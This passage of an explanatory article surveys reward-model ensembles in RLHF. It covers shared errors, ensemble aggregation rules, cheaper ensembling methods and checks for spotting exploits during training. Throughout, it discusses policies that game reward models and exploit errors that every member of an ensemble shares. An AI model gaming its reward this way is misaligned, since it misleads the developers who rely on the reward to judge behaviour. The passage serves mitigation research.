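| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 1.1 |

Low disagreement can mean that the models are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. If every model overrates a response by 0.5, it gets the same scores as an accurately rated response that is 0.5 better. The minimum and the variance penalty use only the scores, so they can't detect the shared error.

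*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about adding reward models to an ensemble. When the errors of the *n* models average out, the trained policy's true reward approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√*n*. If the models share a bias, training instead approaches the policy that is best under their biased average.

Afrin and Shihab also show how searching harder makes errors worse. If the ensemble picks the best of *K* responses, the expected amount by which it overrates its choice is at most

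$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

where *b̄* is the average offset and *v* is a variance-like bound on the average error. For normally distributed errors, *v* can be the variance itself. With 32 responses and σ = 1, the square root is 2.63 for a single model, 2.08 for four models with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.32 for four independent models. The bound requires errors without heavy tails. It also extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved as the search proceeds. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition by moving the policy towards the models' mistakes.

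In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes can look like errors shared by all four.

They also let five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. A very small language model generated the answers, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer.

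| Rule | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the error covariances | 13 |

The single model was chosen, and the rules tuned, on separate problems. No rule was clearly better or worse than the mean. Compared with the single models overall, the five-model mean increased the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). This was a small test on one kind of question, but its results agree with those of *Helping or Herding?*, in which the choice of rule mattered less than the choice of models.

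### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution *p*. For an ensemble, *p* gives each member's score the same probability. An imaginary adversary then replaces *p* with another distribution *Q* to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a price for moving away from *p*:

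$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Bigr\}.$$

The adversary's best choice gives more weight to low rewards:

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

The logarithm of *Q\**/*p* is −*r*/β − ln *Z*, so the price the adversary pays is −𝔼_*Q\**[*r*] − β ln *Z*. Adding the expected reward cancels the first term and leaves

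$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

This is the soft minimum that RVPO applies to different rewards, with *k* = 1/β, so it again approaches the mean for large β and the minimum for small β. For large β, it is approximated by the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), and this approximation is exact if the uncertainty is normally distributed. The table applies both versions to the one-model exploit, where the scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6.

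| β | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.449 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 | −1.511 |

At β = 0.1, the variance-penalized score again falls below the lowest member's score, which no reweighting of the members could justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default because a small ensemble gives too little information about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of 71% for five members.

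A developer who wants to prevent reward hacking has to choose pessimism deliberately, because it doesn't follow automatically from uncertainty. The paper also gives a Bayesian derivation, which treats *e*^(*r*/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages it over *p*. The resulting reward, β ln 𝔼_*p*[*e*^(*r*/β)], is never below the mean, and disagreement between the models raises it. With β = 1, the one-model exploit gets 0.90.

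The advice on λ is less convincing. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, while acknowledging that the two can differ. With the drift penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, 500 times the 0.1 used in one set of their PPO runs. Even then, the shared exploit would score 0.87, higher than the honest answer's 0.60. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, so they did not test this choice of λ in a training run.

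### Cheaper ways to get several opinions

Scoring each response with several large models takes a lot of compute. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) measured training and scoring times for reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. A single model took one hour to train and 382 milliseconds to score a batch of responses, while an ensemble of four took about four hours to train and 1,544 milliseconds to score a batch.

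Most of the computation in a reward model goes into turning the response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A small final layer, or head, turns the embedding into a score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained one model with three heads and used the lowest of their scores. In PPO training with 1.3-billion-parameter models, this gave a gold reward similar to using three separate models, and training the reward model took one pass through the data instead of three. But the heads use the same embedding, so they are likely to share even more errors than separate models from one pretraining run. The experiment doesn't include models from separate pretraining runs.

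Another option is to merge the models into one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and average their parameters, much as a rewarded soup averages policies. Scoring takes no more compute than it would with a single model. According to *WARM*, averaging works because the models share the same pretraining. This rules out models from separate pretraining runs, which were the most useful ensemble members in *Helping or Herding?*. Merging also removes the separate scores, so a developer can no longer measure how much the models disagree.

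UMM-RM merges parts of a model instead. Fu and Xue copy some of its layers into eight "experts", one of which is always active while the others specialize in different inputs. After training, they average the experts into a model of the original size. The process takes about two hours, and the merged model scores a batch as quickly as an ordinary one. GPT-4.1 nano compared the resulting policy with policies trained on four-member ensembles:

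| Ensemble rule | UMM-RM wins | Ties | UMM-RM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

These figures are for the best version, which had six specialized experts active at a time during training. With four, it lost to the mean more often (17.1%) than it won (11.8%). The gold reward also fell after its peak in UMM-RM's own training runs, so the merged model reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The results depend on the weight of the always-active expert, and a low weight of 0.1 led to clear reward hacking.

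A different approach asks how familiar a response looks to one reward model. In Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the uncertainty of a response with embedding *e* is

$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the *e_i* are the embeddings of the responses in the preference data, *I* is the identity matrix, and *b* and *c* are constants. *U* is small if the preference data contain many similar responses and large if they contain few. Unlike disagreement, it can be large when several reward models would all make the same mistake. But it also penalizes good responses of an unfamiliar kind, and it can miss an exploit whose embedding looks ordinary.

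Zhang and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter reward model using this penalty with an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. Judges preferred the resulting policy's summaries 64% of the time and the ensemble's 26%. For dialogue, the split was 39.5% to 31%. Their main method, AdvPO, instead finds the plausible reward head that gives the policy the lowest average reward, so it takes a minimum of averages. It beat the ensemble by a wider margin, 77% to 20% on summaries and 43% to 30.5% on dialogue. Part of this gain came from comparing the policy's responses with good reference answers. AdvPO's lead over ordinary PPO with the same reference answers was 55% to 39% on summaries. These policy comparisons don't include an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models, so they show an advantage only at a similar total size.

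### Checks before and during training

A developer can estimate how many independent models an ensemble is equivalent to by correlating its members' errors. This requires responses of known quality, such as maths answers checked by a program or texts rated by people. The developer puts the models' scores on the same scale as the quality ratings, subtracts the rating from each score, and removes each model's average error for the prompt. The correlation between the remaining errors is ρ. Correlating the raw scores would be misleading because accurate models give similar scores even when their errors are independent.

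Noise in the quality ratings enters every model's error and makes ρ look too high. Afrin and Shihab suggest calculating the errors twice, with two independent measures of quality, and taking covariances between the two sets. The noise then cancels on average. But good independent measures are hard to find. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab kept out of the ensembles had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Open-ended prompts may therefore need human ratings.

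Disagreement is worth measuring on the responses the policy currently produces. Eisenstein and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between their reward models on the original preference data. Differences appeared only when optimization changed the responses. During their reinforcement learning runs, the models ranked sampled responses less similarly over time, especially with a weak drift penalty. A steady rise in disagreement suggests that the policy is exploiting individual reward models. If disagreement doesn't rise, that is weak evidence of safety, particularly with the variance penalty, which directly discourages disagreement.

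Simple statistics can reveal some exploits that disagreement between the reward models misses. A developer can compare the policy's responses with the preference data on length, the share of responses that use lists, the amount of copying and the number of figures mentioned. A rise in list use from 8% to 50% is obvious even if every reward model gives those responses high scores.

The developer also needs an evaluator that isn't used in training. It should come from a different pretraining run and, if possible, learn from different preference data. *Helping or Herding?* found more reward hacking when it evaluated with PaLM 2, a separate language model, than with the larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. The developer also shouldn't use the evaluator to choose λ, the ensemble members or the final checkpoint, since repeated selection can exploit its errors too.

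If the ensemble's reward rises while the independent evaluation falls, the developer can use the members' disagreement to decide what to try next. If disagreement is rising, a more conservative rule or more varied members could reduce the errors. If it stays low, the members probably share the error, and the developer needs new preference data that include the exploit, or a stronger drift penalty.
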